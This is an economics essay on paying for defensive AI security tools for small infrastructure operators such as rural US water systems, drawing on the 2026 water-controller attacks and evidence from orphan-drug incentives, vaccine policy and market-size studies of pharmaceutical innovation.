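# Paying for defensive AI for small infrastructure operators: orphan-drug incentives, advance market commitments, prizes and public procurement

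## Why security sellers neglect small infrastructure operators

Small infrastructure operators run essential services with little or no security staff or budget. In the United States they include tens of thousands of town water systems, along with rural hospitals, local electric utilities and community banks. Criminals and foreign governments attack their computer systems, and now use AI for part of the work. Defensive AI tools find and fix software flaws, watch networks for intrusion, or help staff respond to an attack. Companies build these tools mainly for customers with money to spend on security, and small operators have very little.

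Governments and donors have faced this kind of problem before, notably with drugs for rare diseases and vaccines for poor countries. They responded by changing rewards or demand so that firms would develop and sell products the market would otherwise neglect, an approach economists call market shaping. Whether the same methods would work for defensive AI depends a good deal on why firms neglect small operators.

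### The 2026 attacks on water systems

In late July 2026 attackers disrupted municipal water systems across the United States. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted incidents in at least seven states in their public notice of 30 July, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). By 10 August officials put the number at a dozen states or more, with 30 or more systems in Minnesota alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). Late in August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps infrastructure operators with security, gave the first national figure. It had seen attackers target more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the sector during July, according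 to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Some of the targeted systems may have kept running normally throughout.

The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps. These controllers are a type of operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. Many of the targeted controllers were connected directly to the internet, most often through a cellular modem. The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords, and the operators lost their view of the equipment and sometimes their control over it. CISA (2026) reported that this led to boil-water notices and long stretches of manual operation. Utilities also told the FBI of flooding and lost pressure. When a pipe loses pressure, untreated groundwater can seep in.

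Most of the damage was brief. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped, and residents relied on a storage tank for a couple of hours until workers restarted the pump by hand. Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, declared a short state of emergency, and Clayton County, outside Atlanta, told residents to boil their water for a time. McLaughlin (2026) reported for NPR, in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, that the attackers did not manage to compromise the water supply itself.

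US intelligence agencies are confident that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps ran the campaign, which came in the sixth month of a war between the two countries. As of mid-August, the US government had not formally attributed the attacks, no group had claimed them, and President Trump had said he did not think Iran was responsible.

The FBI, EPA and CISA did not mention AI in their July notices, and the attackers hardly needed it, because some of the devices still had their factory-set usernames and passwords. Five federal agencies did mention AI in a separate warning about Siemens controllers. According to Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*, those attackers use internet scanning services and AI-assisted scripts to find vulnerable equipment, and water is among the sectors they target most. The July campaign is therefore good evidence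 of how weak the defences are, but only indirect evidence about AI-assisted attacks.

### How small the operators are

The firmest figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, which serve the same homes all year. Of these, 81% serve 3,300 people or fewer and together supply 7% of customers. Fewer than 10% serve 10,000 people or more, and those supply 84%.

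Some 40,000 small systems share about 23 million customers, or roughly 570 people each. The large systems average at least 55,000 people each, about a hundred times as many. Suppose, using invented prices, that a seller charges $10,000 for a year of security monitoring whatever the size of the plant, and that each household of 2.5 people pays $600 a year for water. The monitoring would take 7% of the average small system's revenue of about $140,000 a year, which must also cover chemicals, pipes and wages. The average large system would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue.

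Small operators also tend to have few staff. Cavendish, Vermont, has two water and wastewater operators, one of whom, Chris Hughes, told NPR that he was "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, puts many small water systems below what people in the field call the "cyber poverty line", meaning that they lack the money, staff and knowledge to protect themselves. Kramer and colleagues also write that about 80% of US water systems lack even basic security practices, but they take that number from a senator's press release, so it deserves less weight than the counts of systems and customers.

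The Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center (WaterISAC) is a nonprofit that sends threat warnings to its dues-paying members. Only 1% of the nation's community drinking water systems belong, because the fees are too high for small operators, according to *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026), an overview from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. Price may not be the only reason. Chris Harris, who heads the Arkansas Rural Water Association, told reporters that people in a town of 300 do not see why Iran would care about them, and someone who expects no attack has little reason to pay for warnings at any price.

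Other sectors have similar buyers. More than 1,300 American hospitals hold "critical access" status, a federal category for mostly rural hospitals with no more than 25 inpatient beds. About 2,000 towns and public bodies run their own electric utilities, and some 900 more utilities are cooperatives owned by their customers. Most of these utilities serve far fewer people than the big investor-owned power companies.

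### Five reasons for the neglect

Low ability to pay is the most obvious reason, and the arithmetic above explains most of it. Much of the cost of security is fixed, because someone has to configure the firewall and read the alerts whether a plant serves 500 people or 500,000. Larger systems can spread that cost over more customers and hire specialists. Small ones can raise their rates, but that is politically difficult in a small town. Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, which protects industrial equipment, thinks it would be hard to ask the public for even 15 cents more on the water bill. Congress has authorised grants and technical help for small systems but has not funded some of the programmes.

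Reaching these customers would be expensive even if each had a reasonable budget. A company can serve a large city under one contract. Covering the same number of people through small systems would take about a hundred contracts, each with a town board and a part-time clerk. Selling to them is also slow. In 2025 the US Department of Agriculture finished a year-long pilot in which technicians who already visited rural utilities added security to their rounds. They completed 24 full assessments and made nearly 300 direct contacts, and they found that utilities were most willing to engage with someone who came in person and used plain language. Finding customers this way is expensive when each can spend only a few thousand dollars.

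Middlemen reduce this cost, since many small utilities rely on an outside contractor to install and connect their equipment, and a security company could sell to that contractor. But the July attacks showed that sharing a contractor is also risky. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups from third parties, which let an attacker who had succeeded once use the same method on the contractor's other customers.

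Some of the harm from a successful attack falls on people other than the operator, which economists call an externality. An operator that weighs only its own losses will therefore buy too little protection. *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) gives the example of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company that criminals shut down in 2021. Its weak security led to emergency declarations in 17 states and shortages for millions of people, many of whom were not its customers.

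Water fits this account less well than fuel does. Water systems mostly do not connect to one another, so an outage stays within one community, and the people who lose water are largely the people who pay the bills. This gives a town good reason to protect itself. But a wartime attack also harms people outside the town. Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, thinks Iran wanted to show it could cut off water to military bases and data centres, and to undermine public trust in the government. A town of 1,700 people would bear the whole cost of resisting such a campaign but receive a tiny part of the national benefit.

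The law can make operators take account of harm to others, but federal rules require security assessments only from water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. In 2023 the EPA tried to have states check the security of water systems during routine inspections. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, arguing in part that the plan burdened small towns, and the EPA withdrew it.

Buyers also cannot tell good security from bad. Healey and colleagues apply an argument that the economist George Akerlof made about used cars. In an illustrative market, half the monitoring services on sale are good. A good one is worth $10,000 to a utility and costs $8,000 to provide, while a poor one is worth $2,000 and costs $1,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average value, $6,000. Good sellers cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and the buyer ends up with a poor service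 for $2,000 or less. Healey and colleagues think that even a professional security chief has no easy way to judge whether a product is secure. A water operator with no computer staff is in a worse position, and a year without an attack doesn't help it judge, because a useless product and an excellent one look the same until somebody attacks.

The last reason is the equipment. Security companies build mostly for office computers, which run a few common operating systems and accept frequent updates. The controllers in a treatment plant may be decades old. Mike Searight, former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told NPR that operators cannot update these devices on demand, because the manufacturer must first certify the fix and the plant may have to go offline. Sometimes no fix exists, because manufacturers stop releasing security patches for models they no longer support. A tool that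 suits a hospital's laptops can therefore be useless, or even dangerous, on a chlorine pump, and a company that adapts its product for the pump must recover the extra cost from the customers with the least to spend.

### The case that the market does enough

Some people doubt that there is a failure here for public money to correct. Private companies provide most of the world's computer security, and some of it reaches small operators without their doing anything. When Microsoft or Google improves its products, billions of devices become safer, including those in a rural clinic. Some operators also have good reason to spend little. Roy Hesemann, who runs the utilities in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, has refused to connect the water system to the internet since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the July campaign had little effect on the city. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators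 Association kept remote monitoring out of his plant because keeping it secure would take too much time, money and expertise. A plant like that needs few security products, so it would be a mistake to count it as underserved.

Public buyers can also choose badly. In the 1980s the US Defense Department wrote security criteria for commercial computers, and products that met them cost so much that government agencies bought cheaper, less secure machines.

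Subsidies can also displace operators' own spending. Suppose a government pays $1,000 towards a security tool for each of 1,000 utilities, and 600 of them would have bought it anyway. The programme has spent $1 million and produced 400 extra purchases, so each extra purchase cost $2,500. Any estimate of what a subsidy achieved therefore needs an estimate of the counterfactual, which here is how many utilities would have bought the tool without it. Free help can do further damage if operators put off their own spending in the hope of getting more help, or if it drives out the few small firms that sell to rural customers.

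The evidence for and against these objections is thin. Healey and colleagues, who believe the market failures are real, describe the research on those failures as mostly anecdotes and examples, and they concede that regulation may have gone too far in some sectors. Displacement looks like a minor worry for the smallest water systems, because they have so little private spending to displace, but it is a much larger worry for utilities that already have a security budget.

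The argument that small operators are safe because they hold little of value is even weaker now, because it assumes that an attacker chooses victims one at a time and weighs the effort against the reward. The July attackers appear to have looked for exposed controllers and attacked whatever they found, and CISA warned that they were targeting water organisations of all sizes. If scanning and scripting are getting easier, as the warning about Siemens equipment suggests, being small will protect a town even less.

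Some large water systems are vulnerable too. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general assessed 1,062 water systems that each served 50,000 people or more, and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 of them. Those 97 served about 26.6 million people, more than all the small systems combined. A funder who wanted to protect as many people as possible per dollar might well start with them. The case for funding small operators instead is that they give an attacker many more separate places to disrupt, and that large systems can afford to fix their own problems.

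### Three gaps

"Small operators lack good security" can describe three different situations, and money spent on the wrong one does very little.

A **product gap** exists where nobody sells a tool that suits the operator. Protection for old controllers that manufacturers no longer patch comes close to this, and so does defensive AI for operational technology. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding Vanderbilt University and Braun's group to train AI agents to defend water equipment in real time.

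A **purchase gap** exists when a suitable product is on sale but operators do not buy it because of its price, doubts about its quality or a belief that no one will attack them. WaterISAC membership is the clearest case, as 99% of community drinking water systems go without it.

A **use gap** exists when an operator already has a protection but does not use it. One example is a controller that has a password feature but still uses its factory password. The measure that matters is uptake, the share of eligible operators who install a tool and keep using it. After the July attacks, Harris's association urged its members in Arkansas to take exposed devices offline, which requires no new product, but Harris was unsure how many did.

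By this division, the July attacks were mostly a problem of use and partly one of purchasing. The FBI, EPA and CISA mainly recommended taking controllers off the open internet, setting strong passwords and limiting which computers may connect. Some of these steps need only a gateway or a firewall that has been on the market for years. Gus Serino, a control systems consultant, said the effort and expense of fixing such systems is "not that much". A reward for inventing a more advanced tool would not have helped Braham much that week.

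That conclusion has limits. CISA noted that contractors had installed some of the modems and that these appeared in no inventory, so an operator could follow all the advice and still miss one. When a town leaves a password unchanged, it is often because nobody has the job of changing it. Defensive AI might narrow the use gap if it did the work of the missing employee, by finding the forgotten modem and guiding the operator through the repair. It would widen the gap if it produced alerts for a specialist to read, because the town has no specialist.

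### Push and pull funding

Funders can pay for a neglected product through push or pull funding. Push funding pays for research or development before there is any result, such as through a grant to a university laboratory. Pull funding pays only for a result or a sale, such as through a prize or a promise to buy. They differ mostly in who bears the risk of failure. If a funder gives a company $5 million to build an intrusion detector for old controllers and the detector does not work, the funder loses the $5 million. If the funder instead promises $5 million for a detector that passes a test and the detector fails, the company loses whatever it spent on trying. Pull funding therefore protects public money, but it works only if the funder can describe the result in advance and check it, and only for companies that can find the money to start.

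The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international panel of experts, lists incentives of this kind among the ways to fund society's resilience to harm from AI. Four have a long enough record in health and energy to learn from:

- Orphan-drug incentives reward companies for developing treatments for rare diseases, chiefly through market exclusivity, a period in which the regulator will not approve a rival version of the product for the same use, along with some push funding for the research.
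- An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists or before anyone produces it at scale, to subsidise purchases of it on set terms.
- An inducement prize is a reward, announced in advance, for the first or best solution to a stated problem.
- Public procurement means that a government buys the product itself, and a close relative is the subsidy that covers part of the price when an operator buys.

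## How a larger market changes what firms develop

All four instruments work by changing a company's estimate of whether a product will be profitable. Most of the evidence on how strongly companies respond comes from medicine, where regulators record the dates of approvals and where changes in policy and population have made some markets grow and others shrink.

### The developer's decision

A company can compare what it expects to earn from a product with what it must spend first. It should go ahead if

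*p* × *m* × *S* > *F*

Here *p* is the probability that the product works and reaches the market. *S* is its lifetime sales if it does, discounted because money that arrives later is worth less. The margin *m* is the share of those sales left after the cost of making, selling and supporting each unit. *F* is the fixed cost of development, which stays the same however many customers buy.

In an example with invented numbers, an intrusion detector for old water plant controllers costs $6 million to develop and has an even chance of success. About 2,000 utilities would each pay $2,000 a year for five years, and serving each one costs the company $1,200 a year, a margin of 40%. At a 10% interest rate, five years of sales at $4 million a year are worth about $15 million today. The expected return is 0.5 × 0.4 × $15 million, or $3 million, which is half the cost of development. The company therefore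 doesn't build the detector, even though each customer would pay more than it costs to serve.

Each of the four instruments could reverse that decision:

| Instrument | Invented terms | What changes | Expected return | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | $3.0m | $6.0m |
| Orphan-drug incentives | Exclusivity extends sales from five years to ten; $2m grant | *S* rises, *F* falls | $4.9m | $4.0m |
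| Advance market commitment | $1,000 a year added to each utility's payment | *m* and *S* rise | $6.8m | $6.0m |
| Inducement prize | $7m for a detector that passes a test | A payment on success, separate from sales | $6.5m | $6.0m |
| Public procurement | One contract for 4,000 utilities cuts the yearly cost of serving each to $1,000 | *S* and *m* rise | $7.6m | $6.0m |

The prize differs from the other incentives because the winner could collect it without selling to anyone. A prize that attracts many rivals also lowers *p* for each of them. The company has to guess the future value of everything on the left of the formula, so a promise affects its decision only as far as the company believes it. A company that expects buyers to force the price down once it has spent the $6 million (the hold-up problem) will use a lower margin in the formula.

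Companies also choose how much to spend, as well as whether to start. Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025), in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, set out a standard model that goes back to the economist William Nordhaus. Each extra dollar of research raises the probability of success, but by less than the dollar before it, and the company keeps spending until

*p*′(*I*) × *π* / (1 + *r*) = *φ*′(*I*)

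where *I* is research spending, *p*′(*I*) is the gain in probability from one more dollar, *π* is the profit if the product succeeds, *r* is the interest rate, and *φ*′(*I*) is what that extra dollar costs the company. It costs more than a dollar if the company has to raise it from outside investors. A larger market raises *π* and so raises spending, even on a product that the company would have developed anyway.

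### Evidence from drugs and vaccines

Measuring how market size affects drug development is difficult because a good drug creates its own market. If heart drugs sell well and companies develop many of them, either fact could explain the other. Researchers therefore look for changes in market size that the drugs did not cause.

The best-known study, Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), used the ageing of the baby boom generation. Acemoglu and Linn sorted American drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey to estimate how much people of each age spent on each category. They held those spending patterns fixed and let only the population and its income change between 1970 and 2000. This "potential market" shrank for drugs taken mostly by young people and grew for those taken by the middle-aged, and drug approvals moved the same way. When a category's potential market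 grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs in it rose by about 4%, and the number of drugs with an entirely new active ingredient rose by 4% to 6%. Approvals of drugs with new ingredients seemed to respond most to the size of the market five years later, as one would expect if companies plan for demand they can foresee.

Acemoglu and Linn left out drugs for rare conditions, partly because those drugs already receive special incentives. Their estimates are therefore weak evidence about very small markets, which are the closest comparison to small operators such as rural water utilities.

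Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, also published in 2004, studied three American policies that more closely resembled a subsidy for security tools. They had made it more profitable to sell vaccines against six diseases or groups of diseases. In 1986 Congress set up a fund that shielded the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu shots in full. All three policies aimed to get more people vaccinated with existing vaccines, not to produce new ones.

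Companies seem to have tested more vaccines when policies enlarged the market for them. Finkelstein compared the affected diseases with 26 others and found 1.2 to 1.3 extra clinical trials a year for each affected disease, compared with an average of about 0.5 before the policies. The spending response was modest, at about 6 cents more a year on development for each extra dollar of expected yearly sales. Approvals of new vaccines did not rise until a policy had been in place for seven years, which is roughly how long a vaccine takes to get from its first human trial to approval.

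Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patent applications, which come earlier in research. The larger market apparently led companies to move existing candidates into expensive trials. If security companies respond the same way, a subsidy for small operators would mostly help companies finish tools they had already started, and a funder who wants a new kind of defence would have to pay for the research as well.

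For most of the diseases, Finkelstein judged the new development to be pure "business stealing", in which companies took customers from one another without improving anyone's health, although the sums involved were small. In one case, the benefits of the new vaccines exceeded those of getting more people to take the old one. In a passage in Healthcare Economist's *Impact of financial incentives on the value of the marginal drug* (2025), the economist Craig Garthwaite makes the related point that a count of new products is an incomplete measure of their benefit. Ten more dashboards for water utilities would count as ten new products even if they did little to improve security.

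In a third study, *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (2015), Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues found a much lower figure for the world market. They estimated that a 1% larger market brings only 0.23% more new drugs, and that each additional new drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue. They used drug sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007, and isolated the changes in market size that came from population, national income and deaths from each type of disease. The $2.5 billion figure fits the break-even formula fairly well. If manufacturing and distribution take about half of revenue, as Dubois and colleagues assume, $1.25 billion is left for development, which accountants had estimated to cost $800 million to $1 billion.

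In their 2014 draft, Dubois and colleagues gave several reasons why the number of products grows less than proportionally with the size of the market. As more companies enter a market, competition lowers their margins. They also duplicate one another's research, and the easy discoveries run out. In a simple version of their model, the number of products grows with the square root of the number of potential customers, so it takes four times as many customers to support twice as many products.

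Marginal Revolution's *Supply is elastic, installment #6437* (2025) reprints Garthwaite's summary of a series of studies in which companies responded to the money value of a market, not simply to the number of patients. By that measure, small water systems are a small market however many there are, because each can pay so little.

### Why the estimates disagree

The elasticity of innovation is the percentage change in new products for each 1% change in market size. Estimates of 4 and 0.23 for the same industry differ partly because they define the market differently. Acemoglu and Linn measured the potential market, and in records of drug use, a 1% rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4% in the actual one. Measured against actual use, their elasticity is therefore closer to 1 or 1.5.

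Geography accounts for another part. The United States supplies about 40% of the drug revenue in the study by Dubois and colleagues but, on another estimate, 64% to 78% of the industry's profits. Filson and colleagues calculate that the 0.23 could be as high as 0.58 for American revenue if companies give little weight to sales elsewhere. They also note that Dubois and colleagues had only 11 years of sales data for each drug and had to estimate the rest of its 20-year life, which may have biased the result towards zero.

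The effect of a larger market also depends on the stage of development. When Medicare began to cover prescription drugs in 2006, the number of drugs entering first human trials rose in the classes that older people use most, reaching 51% above trend by 2008–2010. But many drugs that enter trials fail. Early responses may also fade, because companies that rush into a growing market later find it crowded. In a computer model that Filson published in 2012, lifting price controls in every country almost tripled the number of research programmes at first, but the number then settled about 50% above its starting level.

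Allowing for all this, Filson and colleagues put the long-run elasticity for American revenue between 0.25 and 1.5. A funder who doubled a market would get perhaps a quarter more products at the low end of that range and more than twice as many at the high end.

It is harder to tell how much of the response is new effort and how much moved from elsewhere. Acemoglu and Linn mostly compared drug categories in the same period, so their large estimates describe how companies divide research between diseases. When they dropped that comparison, the elasticity for non-generic drugs fell to 0.22, although other changes over the years may explain part of the fall. Finkelstein found no sign that vaccine trials for the affected diseases had displaced others, and thought this was to be expected in an industry with plenty of capital. Security engineers who understand equipment such as pumps are scarcer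 than capital, so a subsidy for protecting rural water systems could draw some of them away from hospitals or power companies.

Elasticities are of little use for a market that barely exists. Infant vaccination against hepatitis B rose from almost zero to 90% in a decade, and new trials rose from 1.25 to 3.25 a year. Filson and colleagues note that the percentage increase in the market was infinite, so the elasticity comes out as zero, even though development clearly responded. Small operators now spend almost nothing on protection for old controllers. Doubling such a tiny market may produce no product, so a funder would do better to ask whether its money is enough to get one or two companies past break-even.

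### Three layers of defensive AI

A drug is one product from one developer. A defensive AI tool has three layers, and different companies often pay for them.

The **model layer** is the frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. It can read code, find flaws in it and explain an alert in plain language. Its developer trains it for millions of customers and recovers the cost from them. Even if each of the 40,000 small water systems paid $1,000 a year, the total of $40 million would be far too little to change how the developer trains the model. Small operators benefit from each improvement without paying for its development. At this layer, a funder might change the price or conditions of access.

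The **product layer** is the software that makes the model useful in a particular sector. For water, it must identify old controllers on a network, understand the protocols they use and know which commands could stop a pump. Few other customers need exactly this. The break-even formula therefore applies to this layer almost as it does to a drug, and money for small operators could change what companies build.

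The **delivery layer** is the work of installing the tool in each plant and supporting the people who use it. Its cost rises with every site. Funding for it mainly changes how many operators have protection.

Two programmes from 2026 focus mainly on delivery. *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026) reports that DEF CON Franklin, a project run by volunteer security experts, will pay companies to provide their existing monitoring products free to water utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. In October the consulting company Accenture, the security company Dragos and the SANS Institute announced a $10 million foundation for up to 500 utilities, or about $20,000 each. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that Dragos supplies the tools, Accenture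 installs and configures them, and SANS trains the staff.

Finkelstein's vaccine study suggests that funding delivery can also lead to new products, because steady demand gives companies a reason to develop something better. This effect depends on scale and on how long the funding lasts. With the invented figures above, 500 customers would bring the detector's developer an expected return of about $0.8 million, well below the $6 million development cost.

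### Products that cost money every month

*Economic Markets and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Garthwaite, 2025) describes drug development as a long, risky process that needs large investments the company cannot recover if development fails. Once developed, many pills cost little to make, whereas a company that runs a monitoring service pays for computing and staff every month for every customer.

Suppose a pill and a month of monitoring each sell for $100, and the pill costs $10 to make while the monitoring costs $70 to provide. To recover $6 million of development costs, the drug company needs sales of about $6.7 million and the monitoring company needs $20 million. An extra customer therefore contributes much less to recovering the development costs of a service such as monitoring. A higher price helps the service provider more, because if both companies raise their prices by 10%, profit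 per sale rises by 11% for the drug company and 33% for the monitoring company. A 10% price cut reduces profit per sale by the same percentages, so a service provider has more to lose from a buyer who bargains hard.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks from these numbers, since Dubois and colleagues put the cost of making and distributing drugs at around half of revenue. A more lasting difference is that a pill that worked last year will usually work this year, while a security tool needs new detection rules and new tests as attackers change their methods. Part of *F* therefore recurs every year. A funder who pays only once, at launch, does not cover that part and may end up with a tool that nobody maintains.

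### Whether cheap software closes the gap

AI models can now write much of the software that once required a team, so someone could argue that product development will soon need no subsidy. If the hypothetical detector cost $600,000 to develop instead of $6 million, its expected return of $3 million would be five times the cost, and companies would build it without help. The town with no employee to install it would still be no better off. On this view, funders should pay for delivery rather than development.

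AI lowers the cost of writing code, but that is only part of the cost of developing a tool that runs on operational technology. The developer also needs old controllers to test on, which may no longer be on sale, plants willing to host a trial, and perhaps approval from the equipment's manufacturer. Testing matters more than it does for an office tool because a mistake at a treatment plant can stop the water. Suppose that coding and testing each account for $3 million of the detector's $6 million development cost, and that AI cuts the cost of coding by 90%. Development would then cost $3.3 million, which is $0.3 million more than the expected return, so a modest grant for testing would do what previously took a large subsidy.

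How much testing a defensive tool needs depends on what it does. Software that only listens to network traffic and lists the devices it finds can do little harm, and its developer can test it cheaply. A tool that changes a controller's settings or installs fixes by itself needs full testing, but it is also the kind of tool that a plant with no security staff needs.

Software that is cheap to develop is also cheap to copy. *Missing Markets for Innovation* (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2025) finds that investment in research into new uses for existing drugs nearly stops when companies cannot enforce their intellectual property rights. The parallel is loose because security companies have other protection, such as customer relationships and test data that a rival would have to collect again. But if a rival copied the detector and pushed the yearly price down from $2,000 to $1,300, the expected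 return would fall from $3 million to about $0.4 million, and even cheap development might not pay.

Cutting the cost of support could matter more than cutting the cost of code. A technician would still have to drive to the plant to find a forgotten modem, but AI could answer operators' questions and sort alerts. If that halved the yearly cost of serving a utility to $600, the expected return at the original price would rise to $5.3 million. Development would cost $3.3 million with cheaper coding, so the company would build the detector without a subsidy.

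## Orphan-drug incentives

In the 1970s an "orphan drug" was a promising compound that no company would take through the approval process. Companies passed over such drugs because they could not patent them or expected too few buyers, as Raw explains in *Are We Adopting the Orphans, or Creating Them* (2017). L-dopa, still the main treatment for Parkinson's disease, had no sponsor for almost 40 years. By 1982 American regulators had approved only 36 drugs for rare diseases, 10 of them in the previous decade. Congress responded in 1983 with the Orphan Drug Act, which rewards companies for working on rare diseases.

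### What the Act gives a developer

The Act first covered any disease so rare that a company had "no reasonable expectation" of recovering its costs from American sales. That was the right economic test, but few companies applied because they did not want to show the government their financial projections. In 1984 Congress replaced it with a threshold of fewer than 200,000 patients in the United States. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) quotes the health department's inspector general, whose office called the number "an arbitrary ceiling" based on estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. Congress has kept the threshold, although the American population has since grown by more than 90 million. A drug for a more common disease can still qualify if the company shows that the drug would lose money.

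The best-known benefit is market exclusivity, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants for seven years from approval. A federal appeals court had interpreted it as covering the whole disease. A law signed on 3 February 2026 limits it to the use the FDA approved, according to JD Supra's *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*. A rival can still enter by proving its version works better or developing a different drug.

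Exclusivity runs alongside any patents, so it matters most when the patents are weak or about to expire. Half of the orphan drugs approved between 1985 and 1994 had exclusivity that outlasted their patents, compared with 18% of those approved between 2005 and 2014.

The Act also gave companies a tax credit worth 50% of the cost of clinical trials, whether or not the drug succeeded. The Treasury estimated that the credit cost $2.3 billion in 2017 and expected that to reach $15.3 billion by 2027, according to BioCentury's *Tax reform bill cuts Orphan tax credit* (2017). House Republicans proposed abolishing the credit, but the final 2017 tax law cut it to 25%. Congress expected the cut to save $32.5 billion over ten years, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. A company that spends $100 million on trials now bears $75 million after the credit, up from $50 million.

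The smaller benefits are a waiver of the FDA's fee for reviewing a drug, advice from FDA staff on designing trials, and research grants. The waiver was worth more than $1 million per product, according to a 2010 estimate.

### Europe, Japan and the priority review voucher

Japan adopted a similar law in 1993 and the European Union in 2000. Under the European rules, as Bagley and colleagues described them in 2019, a disease qualified if it affected fewer than 5 people in 10,000, and the reward was ten years of exclusivity. Regulators could shorten that to six years if a drug proved very profitable, but they had never done so. Japan also gives ten years of exclusivity and refunds up to half of research costs, but companies must repay the subsidy if the drug's annual sales pass 100 million yen (less than $1 million).

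In 2012 Congress added a different kind of reward for drugs that treat rare childhood diseases. When the FDA approves such a drug, its maker receives a priority review voucher, which it can use on any other drug. The FDA then reviews that second drug in about six months instead of the usual 12, according to BioSpace's *Rare Pediatric Disease Vouchers Reauthorized, PBM Reform Funded*. The company can also sell the voucher, and a buyer with a likely bestseller will pay a great deal to start selling it months earlier. Grabowski, an economist who had looked at extending orphan-drug incentives to the diseases of poor countries, came up with the idea with two colleagues.

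The FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher programme lapsed at the end of 2024. By the time a law revived it in February 2026, the FDA had awarded 63 vouchers for 47 diseases, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*. The programme now runs until September 2029, and the FDA issued the first voucher after the revival within weeks, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026). It is unclear whether vouchers lead to drugs that would not otherwise exist, and Congress has ordered the Government Accountability Office to study the question, according to Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*.

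### Did the Act produce more drugs?

Companies brought out 10 drugs for rare diseases in the decade before 1983 and 274 between 2006 and 2015. About half of all orphan drugs approved in the United States were the first in their class, a much higher share than among other drugs. But drug development changed in many other ways over those years, so these counts alone cannot show how much of the increase came from the incentives.

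*Does Misery Love Company* (Lichtenberg and Waldfogel, 2009) compared growth in the numbers of orphan drugs and other drugs. The two groups grew at about the same rate from 1979 to 1983, but by 1998 there were more than five times as many orphan drugs as in 1979, and fewer than twice as many others. The paper also found, from doctors' records and death statistics, that drug use and survival improved faster for people with rare conditions, especially where doctors prescribed many orphan drugs. The improvement in drug use was small, with the chance that a patient received any drug rising from 5% to 6%, according to a later summary in *The Economics of Pharmaceutical Development* (Matheny, 2013). The comparison also assumes that nothing else over nearly two decades favoured rare diseases.

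Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization*, looked at new clinical trials, which respond to a change in the law sooner than approvals do. From a list of 1,177 uncommon diseases, Yin compared 1,023 below the 200,000 threshold with 148 above it, from 1981 to 1994. Trials for the rare diseases rose 68% more than expected from the trend in the others. Companies started 16 trials for rare diseases in 1983 and 38 in 1984, when the threshold took effect, while trials in the comparison group went from 24 to 22.

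That jump is the best evidence that the Act worked, but it also suggests that companies were finishing drugs they had already shelved. The effect mostly faded within a few years for the rarest diseases. Yin found a more lasting response for diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, though only nine diseases on the list were in that range, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Six other diseases passed 200,000 patients during the period and lost their orphan status, and new trials for them then fell by about 30%.

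Matheny tried a stricter test. A disease with 190,000 patients should be much like one with 210,000, except that only the smaller one qualifies for the incentives, so any effect of the Act should show up as a jump at the threshold. Matheny looked for one in American prescriptions in 1985, 1996 and 2006 and found none. In 1996 the estimated gap was about 2,500 prescriptions, for a disease that would have had about 161,000. One possible reason is that exclusivity raised the prices of some existing drugs, and the drop in their use offset the use of new ones. But the test measures prescriptions rather than new products, and it covers only diseases near the threshold, where companies need help least, so it can't rule out a large effect on a disease with 5,000 patients.

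Much of the later growth in orphan designations clearly had causes other than the Act. The FDA granted fewer than 100 a year until 2003, when scientists completed the Human Genome Project, and 476 in 2017. The Act's terms barely changed in between, but genetic markers made it easier to find small groups of patients who would respond to a drug, and insurers became willing to pay very high prices for such drugs. Bagley and colleagues conclude that the Act now matters less to whether a drug gets developed.

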